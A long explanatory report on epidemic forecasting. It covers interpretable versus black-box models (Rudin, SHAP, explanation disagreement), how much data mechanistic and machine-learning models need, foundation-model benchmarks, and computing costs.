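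### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin objects to the usual way of explaining a black box, which is to build a second model that imitates it. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, the agency could use it instead of the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

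An explanation can reproduce the black box's predictions while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history in the data. Similarly, a flu model that relies on the week of the year and one that relies on temperature would give similar forecasts in most winters, so an explanation based on temperature could fit either.

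Her second argument is that the black box is often unnecessary. In data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was about as accurate as a model with three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came from reading the models' results to find and correct errors in the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds an example from credit scoring, where a single decision tree was right about 72% of the time, comparable to the best neural networks and boosted trees.

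Each of these predictions is about one person or one piece of equipment and is made from a table of facts. They show that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't universal. Agencies have to test whether it exists for epidemic forecasts.

### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models do well so often. The statistician Leo Breiman had noticed that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and he named this after *Rashomon*, the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

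$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models under consideration, *L* is the error, *f*\* is the best model and ε is the extra error the agency will tolerate. If the best model is off by 20 admissions on average and the agency would accept 21, then ε is 1.

When outcomes are noisy, no model can predict them closely, so a large and varied set of models has nearly the same error. If every complicated function has a simple one close to it, a large enough set will include some simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which simple models with nearly the same error provably exist. Rudin doesn't expect the argument to hold where there is little noise, as in image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair and very complex networks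 dominate.

Noise in next week's flu admissions doesn't by itself guarantee that a simple model will forecast them well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an accurate simple model probably exists if several very different algorithms perform about equally well. A health department could compare algorithms this way on past seasons. If boosted trees, a neural network and a six-week autoregressive model all had nearly the same WIS, the department would have little reason to choose a model that nobody can interpret.

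However, Breiman originally used the Rashomon effect to criticise people who draw conclusions about nature from a fitted model. Two statisticians can fit the same data well with different models and reach different accounts of what produced it. The five-day and ten-day versions of the city's epidemic are an example. Rudin accepts the point and recommends studying causes with separate methods. A simple model therefore shows how a forecast was made, but not necessarily how flu spreads. For example, an official can easily read the weights in an autoregressive model but can't use them to estimate the effect of masks. Rudin's argument is a good reason to prefer readable models to black boxes, but not to prefer mechanistic models to simple statistical ones.

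She has also proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Epidemic forecasters could follow the weaker rule with little extra work, because forecasting hubs already score both types of model on the same outcomes.

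### How SHAP divides up a forecast

The best-known tool for explaining individual predictions is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from a method in game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average forecast and divides the difference between that average and the actual forecast among the features. The share of feature *i* is

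$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the forecast the model would give on average if only the features in *S* were known. The fraction makes the formula an average over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a black-box model has two features, recent cases and temperature. Its average forecast is 100 admissions when neither feature is known, 140 when only recent cases are known, 120 when only temperature is known, and 180 when both are known.

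| Order of adding features | Added by recent cases | Added by temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, then temperature | 140 − 100 = 40 | 180 − 140 = 40 |
| Temperature, then cases | 180 − 120 = 60 | 120 − 100 = 20 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **50** | **30** |

The values add up to the forecast (100 + 50 + 30 = 180), a property Lundberg and Lee call *local accuracy*. They prove that SHAP is the only method of this additive kind that has local accuracy, assigns zero to a missing feature, and never lowers a feature's share when the model changes to rely on it more.

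SHAP values leave out a lot, even though their sum is exact. On their own, the two features add 40 and 20 admissions, so another 20 of the 180 come from the combination of high case counts and cold weather. SHAP gives half of that to each feature, and an official who sees only 50 and 30 can't tell that there was an interaction. The values also don't show what the forecast would be if cases fell by a tenth, because many different models could produce the same four numbers. The number of groups doubles with each extra feature. Flusion's main component has 114 features and therefore about 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> groups, so software has to sample them or use shortcuts designed for particular types of model.

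Correlated features also make explanations harder to interpret. Suppose a model ignores temperature and forecasts 180 cases because recent cases are high. Its average forecast is 100 overall but 120 in weeks this cold, because cold weeks tend to have more cases. Lundberg and Lee's definition gives temperature a value of 10 and recent cases a value of 70, even though the model ignores temperature. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, so it averages over combinations such as January temperatures with July case counts. It gives temperature 0 and recent cases 80. Both sets of numbers are called SHAP values, and an official may not know which the software calculated.

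### Attribution is not cause

In the model that does use temperature, the SHAP value of 30 for temperature doesn't mean that cold weather put 30 people in hospital. The model may rely on temperature because cold weeks coincide with school terms and indoor gatherings. In an unusually warm week with schools open, the forecast would drop, but infections might not. The SHAP value of 50 for recent cases isn't a causal effect either. A testing campaign that doubled reported cases would raise that value even if infections stayed the same.

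*A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the average absolute SHAP value of each feature in a flu model for Anhui Province, China. The previous week's cases ranked first at about 263, followed by the share of tests positive for influenza A at 141 and for its subtype H3N2 at 71. Maximum temperature had a value of 28. A decision maker can learn from these values that the model mostly extrapolates from the recent past. The values don't show that H3N2 matters half as much as influenza A, because every H3N2 infection is also an influenza A infection and SHAP divides the credit between the two features. An official also can't use them to estimate the effect of a vaccination campaign.

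Mistaking an attribution for a cause can be dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A faithful explanation of the network would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor who read this as medical advice might send asthmatic patients home. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) warns that methods built for prediction don't identify risk factors. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on healthcare AI, calls the confusion a real concern but expects health workers to cope with the distinction once they know about it.

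### When explanation methods disagree

SHAP and other explanation methods often give different answers about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often come across disagreements. One remembered a refused loan where one method showed that a past bankruptcy had counted towards refusal and another showed that it had counted against refusal. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data.

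One of their measures is the share of top features that two methods have in common. If each method lists five features for a flu forecast and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. Full agreement by this measure can still leave differences in how the features are ranked or in the direction of their effects, so they measure those separately.

They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The people interviewed worked in technology and finance, so the percentages may not apply to health agencies, but an epidemiologist has no obvious advantage in choosing between conflicting explanations. Methods can also differ because they answer slightly different questions, as the two versions of SHAP do, so disagreement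 doesn't prove that every method is wrong.

Officials can learn something about a black box without choosing between these methods. Mangalam and Kiyono call a model *interrogable* if people can test how it behaves even though they can't read it. An agency could take a past week, double the case counts to imitate a testing campaign, and see how far the forecast rises. A large rise would show the people using the forecast that increased testing can inflate it, though it wouldn't explain how the model produced the forecast.

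### The case for trusting a tested black box

Doctors have never had to know why a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They use both drugs because experience and trials show that the drugs help. Philosophers call the corresponding view of AI *reliabilism*. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes it as the view that machine-learning models should have to meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, and that some opacity is acceptable if they do.

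Defenders of this view can also point to the harm done by trusting plausible mechanisms. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early because more of the people taking the supplements got cancer and died. If experts can be this wrong about a mechanism, an agency that rejects the more accurate forecast because it can't follow the reasoning may leave patients without beds for the sake of an explanation that could be false. Readable models may even encourage misuse, since people are tempted to act on an association they can see, like the one between asthma and survival.

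*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that doctors can still appraise how a black-box model was developed and tested, much as they appraise a drug trial, for instance by comparing their own patients with those in the training data.

This is a strong argument for using black boxes in some settings, but a test establishes a model's reliability only under conditions like those tested. Hospital models that predict sepsis, including one sold by the records company Epic, have done worse when outside researchers checked them. Conditions change faster in epidemics than in most of medicine. Immunity, testing and behaviour may all differ by the following winter, whereas the human biology behind a drug trial's result stays much the same. Lau and colleagues warn that a model with a good record can start to give wrong forecasts with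 high confidence when the process behind the data shifts. CDC's flu hub has scored many thousands of forecasts, but they come from only about a dozen seasons, and many states peak together within a season, so the forecasts provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

A drug trial compares people who received the treatment with people who didn't, so it estimates the treatment's effect even if the mechanism is unknown. A forecasting record only compares forecasts with outcomes. A good record can justify using a black-box model to decide how many nurses to hire, as long as conditions stay similar, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if a health department recommended masks. The department would need a trial of masks or a transmission model with measured parameters to estimate that.

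Some critics of interpretability call the preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. If so, a hospital's results depend on both the model's accuracy and whether staff use it.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations that are not entirely faithful to a model would still be valuable if they helped people to rely on it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that they sometimes do. The best evidence it cites is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays with the help of AI. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the AI made the radiologists 4.7 percentage points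 more accurate than with the black box alone. They followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its mistakes.

Hatherley and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which explanations that gave no insight produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. In another, explanations failed to reduce *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a computer's output without checking it, and sometimes made it worse. They report that some teams of people and AI performed worse with explanations than without them. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which even supposedly interpretable models made people less able to notice and correct a model's mistakes.

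The results may be mixed because explanations help most when the user can check them. A radiologist can check the highlighted patch of lung for a lesion, but an official who learns that temperature added 30 admissions to a forecast has nothing comparable to examine.

Experiments with epidemic forecasts are rare. In *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, Hu, Han and Liu (2026) asked 12 public health practitioners, including epidemiologists and hospital capacity managers, to rate forecasts of flu admissions from three systems. The forecasts covered 30 past situations in which reporting had been disrupted, for example by holidays. The systems were ARIMA, a standard autoregressive model; ContiFormer, a neural network; and the team's own EpiMap-LLM, which is built around a language model and came with a two-sentence rationale for each forecast.

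| Average rating out of 5 | ARIMA | ContiFormer | EpiMap-LLM with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps interpret odd-looking data | 2.15 | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Confidence to act on the forecast | 2.40 | 2.75 | 4.10 |
| Overall trust | 2.35 | 2.60 | 4.25 |

The differences in ratings are large, but the study design can't isolate their cause. Only EpiMap-LLM came with a rationale, and its forecasts also differed, so either could have raised its ratings. The practitioners didn't know which system was which, but the extra text made EpiMap-LLM easy to recognise. All the situations involved reporting problems, which EpiMap-LLM was designed to handle. Hu and colleagues call the results preliminary.

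More importantly, they measured ratings rather than decisions. In a separate test on incomplete data, EpiMap-LLM caught 72% of surges, defined as rises of at least 20% over two weeks, while ContiFormer caught 48%. But about a third of EpiMap-LLM's surge warnings were false alarms. Practitioners would be right to trust it more than ContiFormer, but a good explanation should also make them trust it less when it is wrong. Average ratings can't show whether that happened.

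The rationales did have one advantage over a list of SHAP values. A typical one attributed a recent fall in admissions to disrupted reporting and suggested that the true trend was still upward. An official can check for disrupted reporting by phoning a few hospitals to ask whether their reports are late. To test whether such rationales improve decisions, researchers could give three groups of officials the same forecasts, some badly wrong, with a rationale for the first group, an uninformative explanation for the second and no explanation for the third. They could then compare how many beds each group opened with how many patients arrived.

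## How much data each kind of model needs

When Ray and colleagues prepared Flusion for the 2023–24 season, the data on the hospital admissions they had to forecast covered only one normal flu winter, because national reporting had begun in 2020 and there was very little flu during the first two years. A mechanistic model can work with a short record of cases because its equations already describe how an epidemic rises and falls. But it needs other information that case counts don't provide, such as the length of the infectious period.

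### What fixed equations save, and what they cost

In the city from the earlier examples, where R0 is 1.5, the mechanistic model's equations imply that the epidemic stops growing once a third of people have caught the disease. The modeller knows this before seeing a peak and needs data only to estimate the rates. Boosted trees have no such rule built in, so they have to learn from past epidemics when growth tends to slow. If admissions rose in every week of their training data, they will forecast a further rise.

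Statisticians describe the trade-off by splitting a model's error into parts. Imagine rerunning history many times, with different chance events, and refitting the model to each version. The *bias* is the gap between the average of the resulting forecasts and the right answer. The *variance* measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their own average. Together they give the expected squared error:

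$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Noise is chance variation in the outcome, which no model can predict. Fixing the equations in advance, as mechanistic models do, lowers variance because there is less to estimate, but it adds bias if the equations are wrong.

Suppose the right forecast is 180 admissions. The table shows the typical error of three models, excluding noise. The spread is the square root of the variance, so nine independent winters of data reduce it to a third of its value with one.

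| | Bias | Spread, one winter | Typical error, one winter | Spread, nine winters | Typical error, nine winters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equations, slightly wrong | 10 | 10 | 14 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Fixed equations, badly wrong | 40 | 10 | 41 | 3.3 | 40 |
| Flexible model | 0 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

With one winter of data, the slightly wrong equations are about twice as accurate as the flexible model. After nine winters, the flexible model is slightly more accurate. More data hardly improves forecasts from the badly wrong equations, just as counting more cases would not have corrected the estimate of the city's R0 when the modeller left out the latent period.

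The trade-off only roughly follows the boundary between mechanistic and black-box models. A six-week autoregressive model contains no biology, but it also has a fixed form and only a few numbers to learn. A mechanistic model has many numbers to learn if its transmission rate can change every week.

Yu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Key Factors in Predicting Chikungunya and Zika Transmission*, show how much worse a model can fit when its form is wrong. They fitted eight versions of a transmission model to 18 island outbreaks, one of each disease in nine regions of French Polynesia and the French West Indies. Four versions assumed that infection passed directly between people, leaving out the mosquitoes that carry both viruses. They compared the versions using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The best version for each of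 the 18 outbreaks included mosquitoes. For chikungunya in Martinique, every version without them scored at least 21,000 points worse than the best, and statisticians usually treat a difference of ten as strong evidence for the better-scoring model.

Yu and colleagues then used the version with mosquitoes, temperature and rainfall to make forecasts as each outbreak went on. It was about as accurate as ARIMA and exponential smoothing (which extends the recent level and trend of a series) for chikungunya, and slightly more accurate for Zika. So a mechanistic model of roughly the right form can produce usable forecasts from a single outbreak, but here including the biology added little accuracy. The study didn't include a machine-learning model, so it doesn't show how accurate one would have been with such short records.

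### Events per variable in clinical prediction

Clinical researchers have directly studied how much data flexible models need. They often express the size of a dataset as *events per variable*, the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. A dataset with 200 deaths and ten candidate predictors of death has 20 events per variable, however many patients survived.

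Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, used data from three groups of real patients to simulate datasets of different sizes. Logistic regression's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients levelled off at about 20 to 50 events, such as deaths, per predictor. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines were still unstable at more than 200 events per predictor, and performed much better on the data used to fit them than on new patients. With ten predictors, logistic regression would therefore need about 200 to 500 events, and the other methods more than 2,000.

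These figures are a rough guide, since the study is old and didn't include boosted trees. Statisticians have also moved away from a single threshold. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley et al., 2020) bases the calculation on the number of predictors, how well they are likely to explain the outcome, and how common the outcome is. But its formulas are for regression models, and a flexible model may need more data.

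Epidemic forecasting appears to have far too few events for the number of inputs its models use. Flusion's main component has 114 inputs, and if an "event" is a flu season, even a long surveillance record contains only about two dozen events. The shortage may be less severe than this suggests, depending on how much information each state's data adds.

### Why surveillance data are scarcer than they look

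Ten flu seasons of 30 weeks in 50 states give 15,000 weekly figures, which looks like plenty. But the states share the same dominant strain, the same vaccine and the same holidays, so a bad winter in Ohio is usually a bad winter in Indiana. If every pair of *n* states has a correlation of ρ, the number of independent states that would carry the same information about an average season is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

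If the correlation between states is 0.8, fifty states count as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent states. Ten seasons of data from all fifty then amount to about twelve independent observations.

| Correlation between states | Independent states per season | Independent observations in ten seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

Dividing the country more finely doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.8, the figure can't exceed 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, even with data from every county. Another ten winters of data would double the figure, but the department can't wait for them. Some of the winters it already has data for may also be unsuitable. Ray and colleagues left four seasons out of Flusion's training data, two because of the 2009 flu pandemic and two because COVID-19 had suppressed flu.

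The formula applies to what states have in common within a season, such as its severity. States are less alike in other respects, like the random errors in their weekly reports or how a local surge slows down, so a model can learn more about those from 50 states than from one. The effective sample size therefore depends on what the model estimates, and it is smallest for how bad an unusual winter can get, which matters most to hospitals.

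### What happens when a model loses part of its data

Ray and colleagues tested how much Flusion's data mattered by rerunning its components for 2023–24 with some of the training data removed. The full training set combined hospital admissions with two older measures of flu, one from doctor visits and the other from a selected group of hospitals. The relative WIS in the table compares each model with CDC's last-value baseline.

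| Model | Training data | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | All three measures, all places together | 0.625 | 95% |
| Boosted trees | All three measures, each place separately | 0.780 | 89% |
| Autoregressive | Hospital admissions only, all places together | 0.815 | 92% |
| Boosted trees | Hospital admissions only, all places together | 0.857 | 84% |

When both models had only hospital admissions, the simple autoregressive model was more accurate than the boosted trees. The trees were more accurate only when they also had the older measures, which cut their error by 27%. With less data, the trees were also overconfident, and their 95% ranges missed 16% of outcomes instead of the expected 5%.

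Training on all places together also helped a lot, even though states' seasons are similar. The trees were probably learning short-term patterns, such as how a steep rise tends to continue, and random reporting errors partly cancel across places. The older data didn't have to be on a consistent scale. Ray and colleagues had adjusted them for changes in testing, but the relative WIS was slightly better without the adjustments, at 0.600. These results come from one season, so the order of the close ones could easily change in another.

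Measles provides a test over many more years. Lau, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models*, used fortnightly case counts from eight large English cities, mainly from before vaccination. Their mechanistic model, called TSIR, has two equations:

$$E(I_{t+1}) = \beta_{t+1}\, I_t^{\alpha}\, S_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t + B_{t+1} - I_{t+1}$$

The first equation computes expected new cases from current cases *I*, susceptible people *S*, and a contact rate β that follows the same pattern every year. The second adds births *B* to the susceptible group and subtracts the new cases. The exponent α, which Lau and colleagues fixed at 0.98, allows for uneven mixing. The other model was a LASSO regression, which forecast cases from a weighted sum of up to five years of earlier counts and dropped terms that didn't improve the forecast.

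The mechanistic model, TSIR, and the LASSO both learned from data for 1944–51 and forecast measles in London. Their accuracy was similar in the short to medium term when the LASSO could use data from all eight cities, but TSIR was clearly better when the LASSO had only London's data. In this case, TSIR's equations helped about as much as data from the seven other cities.

Fitted to the extra data, the LASSO gave the latest count a weight slightly below one, close to TSIR's exponent. Most other counts from the past year had negative weights, as expected if a recent epidemic uses up susceptible children. The LASSO also forecast about equally well without birth data, which TSIR requires. TSIR's fixed equations were less useful where epidemics were irregular. In New York between 1932 and 1945, the LASSO seemed to follow the size and timing of outbreaks better than TSIR.

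On a larger dataset, a more flexible model did better. Madden, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics*, trained a neural network on data from 1,452 English and Welsh cities and towns. TSIR forecast about as well as the network in large cities one or two fortnights ahead, but the network was better in small towns and at longer range. Some of its advantage came from extra information, because its inputs included cases in nearby towns and in the seven largest cities, while TSIR treated each place separately. When Madden and colleagues trained the network only on data from before 1948, which covered more than a thousand places but only a few years of epidemics, it forecast the size of outbreaks poorly at medium and long range.

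### Whether pretraining replaces local history

A department with a short record could use a pretrained foundation model. Two benchmarks compare such models with ones trained only on epidemic data. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers many diseases, and *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on flu. Two related benchmarks include no foundation models. *IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks trained on some outbreaks can forecast others, and *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) tests whether data from neighbouring places help.

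| Benchmark | Data | Models compared | Mechanistic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panja and colleagues | 40 datasets on eight diseases | 15, including TimesFM and Chronos-2 | None |
| Jafari and colleagues | Flu in ten US regions | 17 neural networks, some of them pretrained, and ARIMA | None |
| Adiga and colleagues | 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases | 11 statistical models and neural networks | None |
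| Lyu and colleagues | 11 datasets, mostly on COVID-19 | 14, including ARIMA and the last-value forecast | Only as additions to neural networks |

None of the four studies tested a mechanistic model on its own. They can show whether pretraining reduces a black-box model's need for local data, but not whether a pretrained model needs less of it than a mechanistic one.

Panja and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence for pretraining. The pretrained model TimesFM had an average rank of 2.2 out of 15 in long-range forecasts, and Chronos-2, also pretrained, came first at shorter ranges. Conventional models did better on mosquito-borne diseases, and boosted trees and other conventional machine-learning models sometimes won on short series with many zeros. A new outbreak typically produces this kind of series, so the advantage of pretraining is least reliable when a health department has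 little past data.

The comparison also favored the foundation models, because Panja and colleagues ran the other models with default settings. All the datasets are public, so the foundation models' pretraining data may have included some of them. The researchers scored only single-number forecasts, so their results don't show how good the models' forecast ranges were.

Jafari and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Their models had about 20 years of weekly data on flu-like illness and forecast one to four weeks ahead. In the table, a lower mean squared error is better.

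| Model | Training | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Flu data only | 0.962 |
| Chronos (best of the versions tested) | General pretraining, no flu data | 0.683 |
| PatchTST, a transformer | Flu data only | 0.439 |
| PatchTST | Road traffic, then flu | 0.422 |
| PatchTST | Flu hospital admissions, then flu | 0.412 |
| Combination of pretrained models | Several sources, then flu | 0.382 |

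Chronos beat ARIMA without having trained on flu, but its error was over 50% higher than that of a transformer trained on the local record. Pretraining that transformer on hospital admissions reduced its error by only 6%. The hospital data came from roughly the last three seasons and may overlap the test period, which would exaggerate the gain. Pretraining on road traffic, which can't have that problem, still reduced the error by 4%.

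In a separate test on six months of data, Jafari and colleagues varied the length of the local flu record. A network called TFT had an error of 0.583 with three years of data and 0.428 with 20 years. Almost all of the improvement was in forecasts two to four weeks ahead. The longer record made one-week forecasts slightly worse. Pretraining on hospital admissions reduced the 20-year error further, to 0.346, so it helped even with a long record. They didn't test whether pretraining could make up for having only three years of data.

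Only three years of data were available for forecasting hospital admissions. Among models that used no other data, the most accurate was a deliberately tiny recurrent network, whose error was 27% lower than PatchTST's. A combination of models that included pretrained ones and used data on flu-like illness was more accurate, but it beat the tiny network by only 5% when that network had the same extra data. An agency with three winters of data should therefore try a small model before a large one.

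Adiga and colleagues collected outbreaks going back to 1910. They trained neural networks on 60% of them, used another 20% for tuning and tested the networks on the rest. ARIMA and exponential smoothing learned only from the early weeks of the outbreak they were forecasting. Each model's score was its weighted interval score (WIS) divided by the actual count, so lower is better. One week ahead, the best networks scored 2.7 and exponential smoothing scored 4.1. Four weeks ahead, a plain neural network scored 3.5 and exponential smoothing scored 7.4. But exponential smoothing was the best of all the models before the peak, when a hospital most needs a warning. Training on thousands of earlier outbreaks therefore helped the networks overall, but not in that phase.

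Even the overall result may be too favourable to the networks. Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to the training and test sets at random, so a network could train on Indiana's flu season and then be tested on Ohio's from the same winter. When states are highly correlated, the training data already contains something close to the test outbreak. A stricter test would keep whole seasons or whole diseases out of the training data.

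Lyu and colleagues retrained their models repeatedly as new data arrived, as a health agency would. None of the models beat the last-value forecast more than half the time, and most did even worse during outbreaks. The small amount of data may be part of the reason, though Lyu and colleagues don't list it among the causes. Each retraining used only the latest 100 observations, just over three months of daily data or less than two years of weekly data. The last-value forecast needs only the most recent observation, so a short record doesn't hurt it.

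The benchmark also tested whether knowledge of transmission could make up for limited data. Adding terms based on the susceptible-infected-recovered equations to the training process often lowered errors by 5–15% for particular models and datasets. But none of these terms helped with every model and dataset, and adding one without first checking that it helped was more likely to do harm. Data from neighbouring states didn't generally help. An AI system tried more than 250 ways to use them, and the resulting program often forecast better without the neighbours' data. One possible reason is that outbreaks in neighbouring states rise and fall together, so the neighbours' data add little to the state's own record.

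Developers have other ways to cope with a short record. Mantis, for example, is pretrained on simulated outbreaks. Google had little past data on RSV, so it had AI write the forecasting program.

### What mechanistic models need instead

A mechanistic model needs data from fewer past epidemics than a black-box model because other sources can supply much of what it requires. Contact diaries can provide contact patterns, patient studies can provide the disease's latent and infectious periods, and antibody surveys (serology) can provide the share of people who are already immune.

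These studies can be small. In the city, narrowing the average infectious period to between four and six days was enough to settle the argument over restrictions. If individual periods have an average of five days and a standard deviation of three, a study of 36 typical patients would give about that precision. A modeller who doesn't know whether 8% or 40% of the city has been infected could find out by giving an accurate antibody test to 100 randomly chosen residents. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if the true figure were 8% and about 10 if it were 40%, so the two ranges wouldn't overlap.

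Madden and colleagues trained two physics-informed neural networks on measles data from London. One used an estimate of the number of susceptible people that the TSIR model had reconstructed from births and cases, while the other had only loose limits on that number. The network with the estimate put measles' R0 at 26.8, broadly in line with earlier research, and the one without it put R0 at 5.7. When forecasting two years ahead, the network with the estimate had an average error of 380 cases, compared with 531 for the other.

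Yu and colleagues had no mosquito counts for the islands. They assumed that the number of mosquitoes in each region had a constant underlying level, adjusted for weather, and inferred that level from the human cases. From the fitted values, they suggest that some islands should concentrate on reducing mosquito numbers and others on preventing bites. But a few months of human cases may not distinguish many mosquitoes from frequent biting, so a health department would want counts from mosquito traps before choosing between these approaches. The model also uses the previous week's temperature and rainfall, so forecasting three weeks ahead requires a weather forecast.

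For a new pathogen, only some of this information exists from the start. Contact diaries from before the outbreak are still useful because they record whom people normally meet, but they go out of date once people start avoiding each other. Early on, the modeller can often assume that almost everyone is susceptible, which is simpler than estimating how much immunity remains from past flu seasons. The natural history of the disease is harder to estimate because the first patients doctors study are often the sickest, and they may stay infectious for longer than most. Antibody tests also take time to develop and check.

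Until household studies and blood samples from the new outbreak produce results, mechanistic modellers have to borrow values from related viruses and give them wide ranges, which makes their projections wide too. A black-box model has no past epidemics of the new disease to learn from, so it has to learn from other diseases or from simulations. Agencies can shorten the wait for a mechanistic model by agreeing in advance how they will follow the first infected households and collect blood samples.

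## Computing cost and expert labour

Once an agency has the data, it still needs computers to run a model and people to build and check it. The computing consists of four tasks: running the model once, fitting it to data, updating it each week, and extending it to more places or diseases. The amount of computing a model needs can differ between these tasks. A simulation that runs in ten minutes, for example, can take months to fit.

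### How the four costs grow

A compartmental model takes the same time to run for a city as for a continent, because it tracks groups rather than people. An agent-based model takes longer as the number of people grows. Shackleton, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *malariasimple*, timed both kinds on simulations of 20 years of malaria. The agent-based model took 59 seconds for 10,000 people where transmission was low, and 538 seconds for 100,000 where it was high. The compartmental model took 2.1 seconds, or 5.7 with bed nets and preventive drugs included. But each added intervention doubles the number of groups, because the model tracks every combination, so ten interventions would need 1,024 times as many groups.

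Computing time also depends on software design. Gao, Li and An (2026) report in *DEpiABS* that simulating a million people for 30 days takes under a minute with one agent-based model, Covasim, and over ten days with another, COVID-ABS.

Fitting a model requires running it many times. Suppose, for example, that it takes 10,000 runs. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, one processor finishes in under two minutes. If each takes 10 minutes, it needs about 69 days, far too long for a weekly forecast. Fitting the model separately to 52 states and territories would take about an hour and a half with the faster runs and almost ten years with the slower ones. Extra processors often give limited help, because many fitting methods use the result of one run to choose the parameters for the next.

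Most of the computing for a black-box model goes into training. Flusion's main component needed 2,300 separate fits to produce its 23 quantiles. Neural networks also need tuning, in which modellers train the network repeatedly with different settings, such as the number of layers. With a foundation model, the developer has already done the training.

| | One run | Fitting | Weekly update | New place or disease |
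|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmental | Grows with the number of groups | Thousands of runs, often minutes or hours | Another fit | Local data for a new place, often new equations for a new disease |
| Agent-based | Grows with the number of people | Thousands of runs, sometimes months | Another fit, often too slow | A new simulated population and another fit |
| Boosted trees | Very little | Grows with data, features, trees and quantiles | Quick retraining, or none | One model can cover many places, but a new disease needs past data |
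| Neural network | Little | Many training runs to choose settings | Retraining, or none | As for boosted trees, often with new tuning |
| Foundation model | Grows with the length and number of series | None for the agency | New data as input | Another series as input |

### Replacing a slow model with a fast one

Shackleton and colleagues built their compartmental model by hand to approximate the individual-based model, and it cut computing time by 90.2% to 99.6%. The two models' estimates of how much an intervention reduces malaria cases differed by less than four percentage points on average. The compartmental model does lose some detail. If everyone receives a bed net and 40% of people stop using theirs, everyone in the compartmental model has a net that is 60% effective, while 40% of people in the individual-based model have no direct protection. Shackleton and colleagues still recommend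 the individual-based model for small populations and places close to eliminating malaria, where chance matters more.

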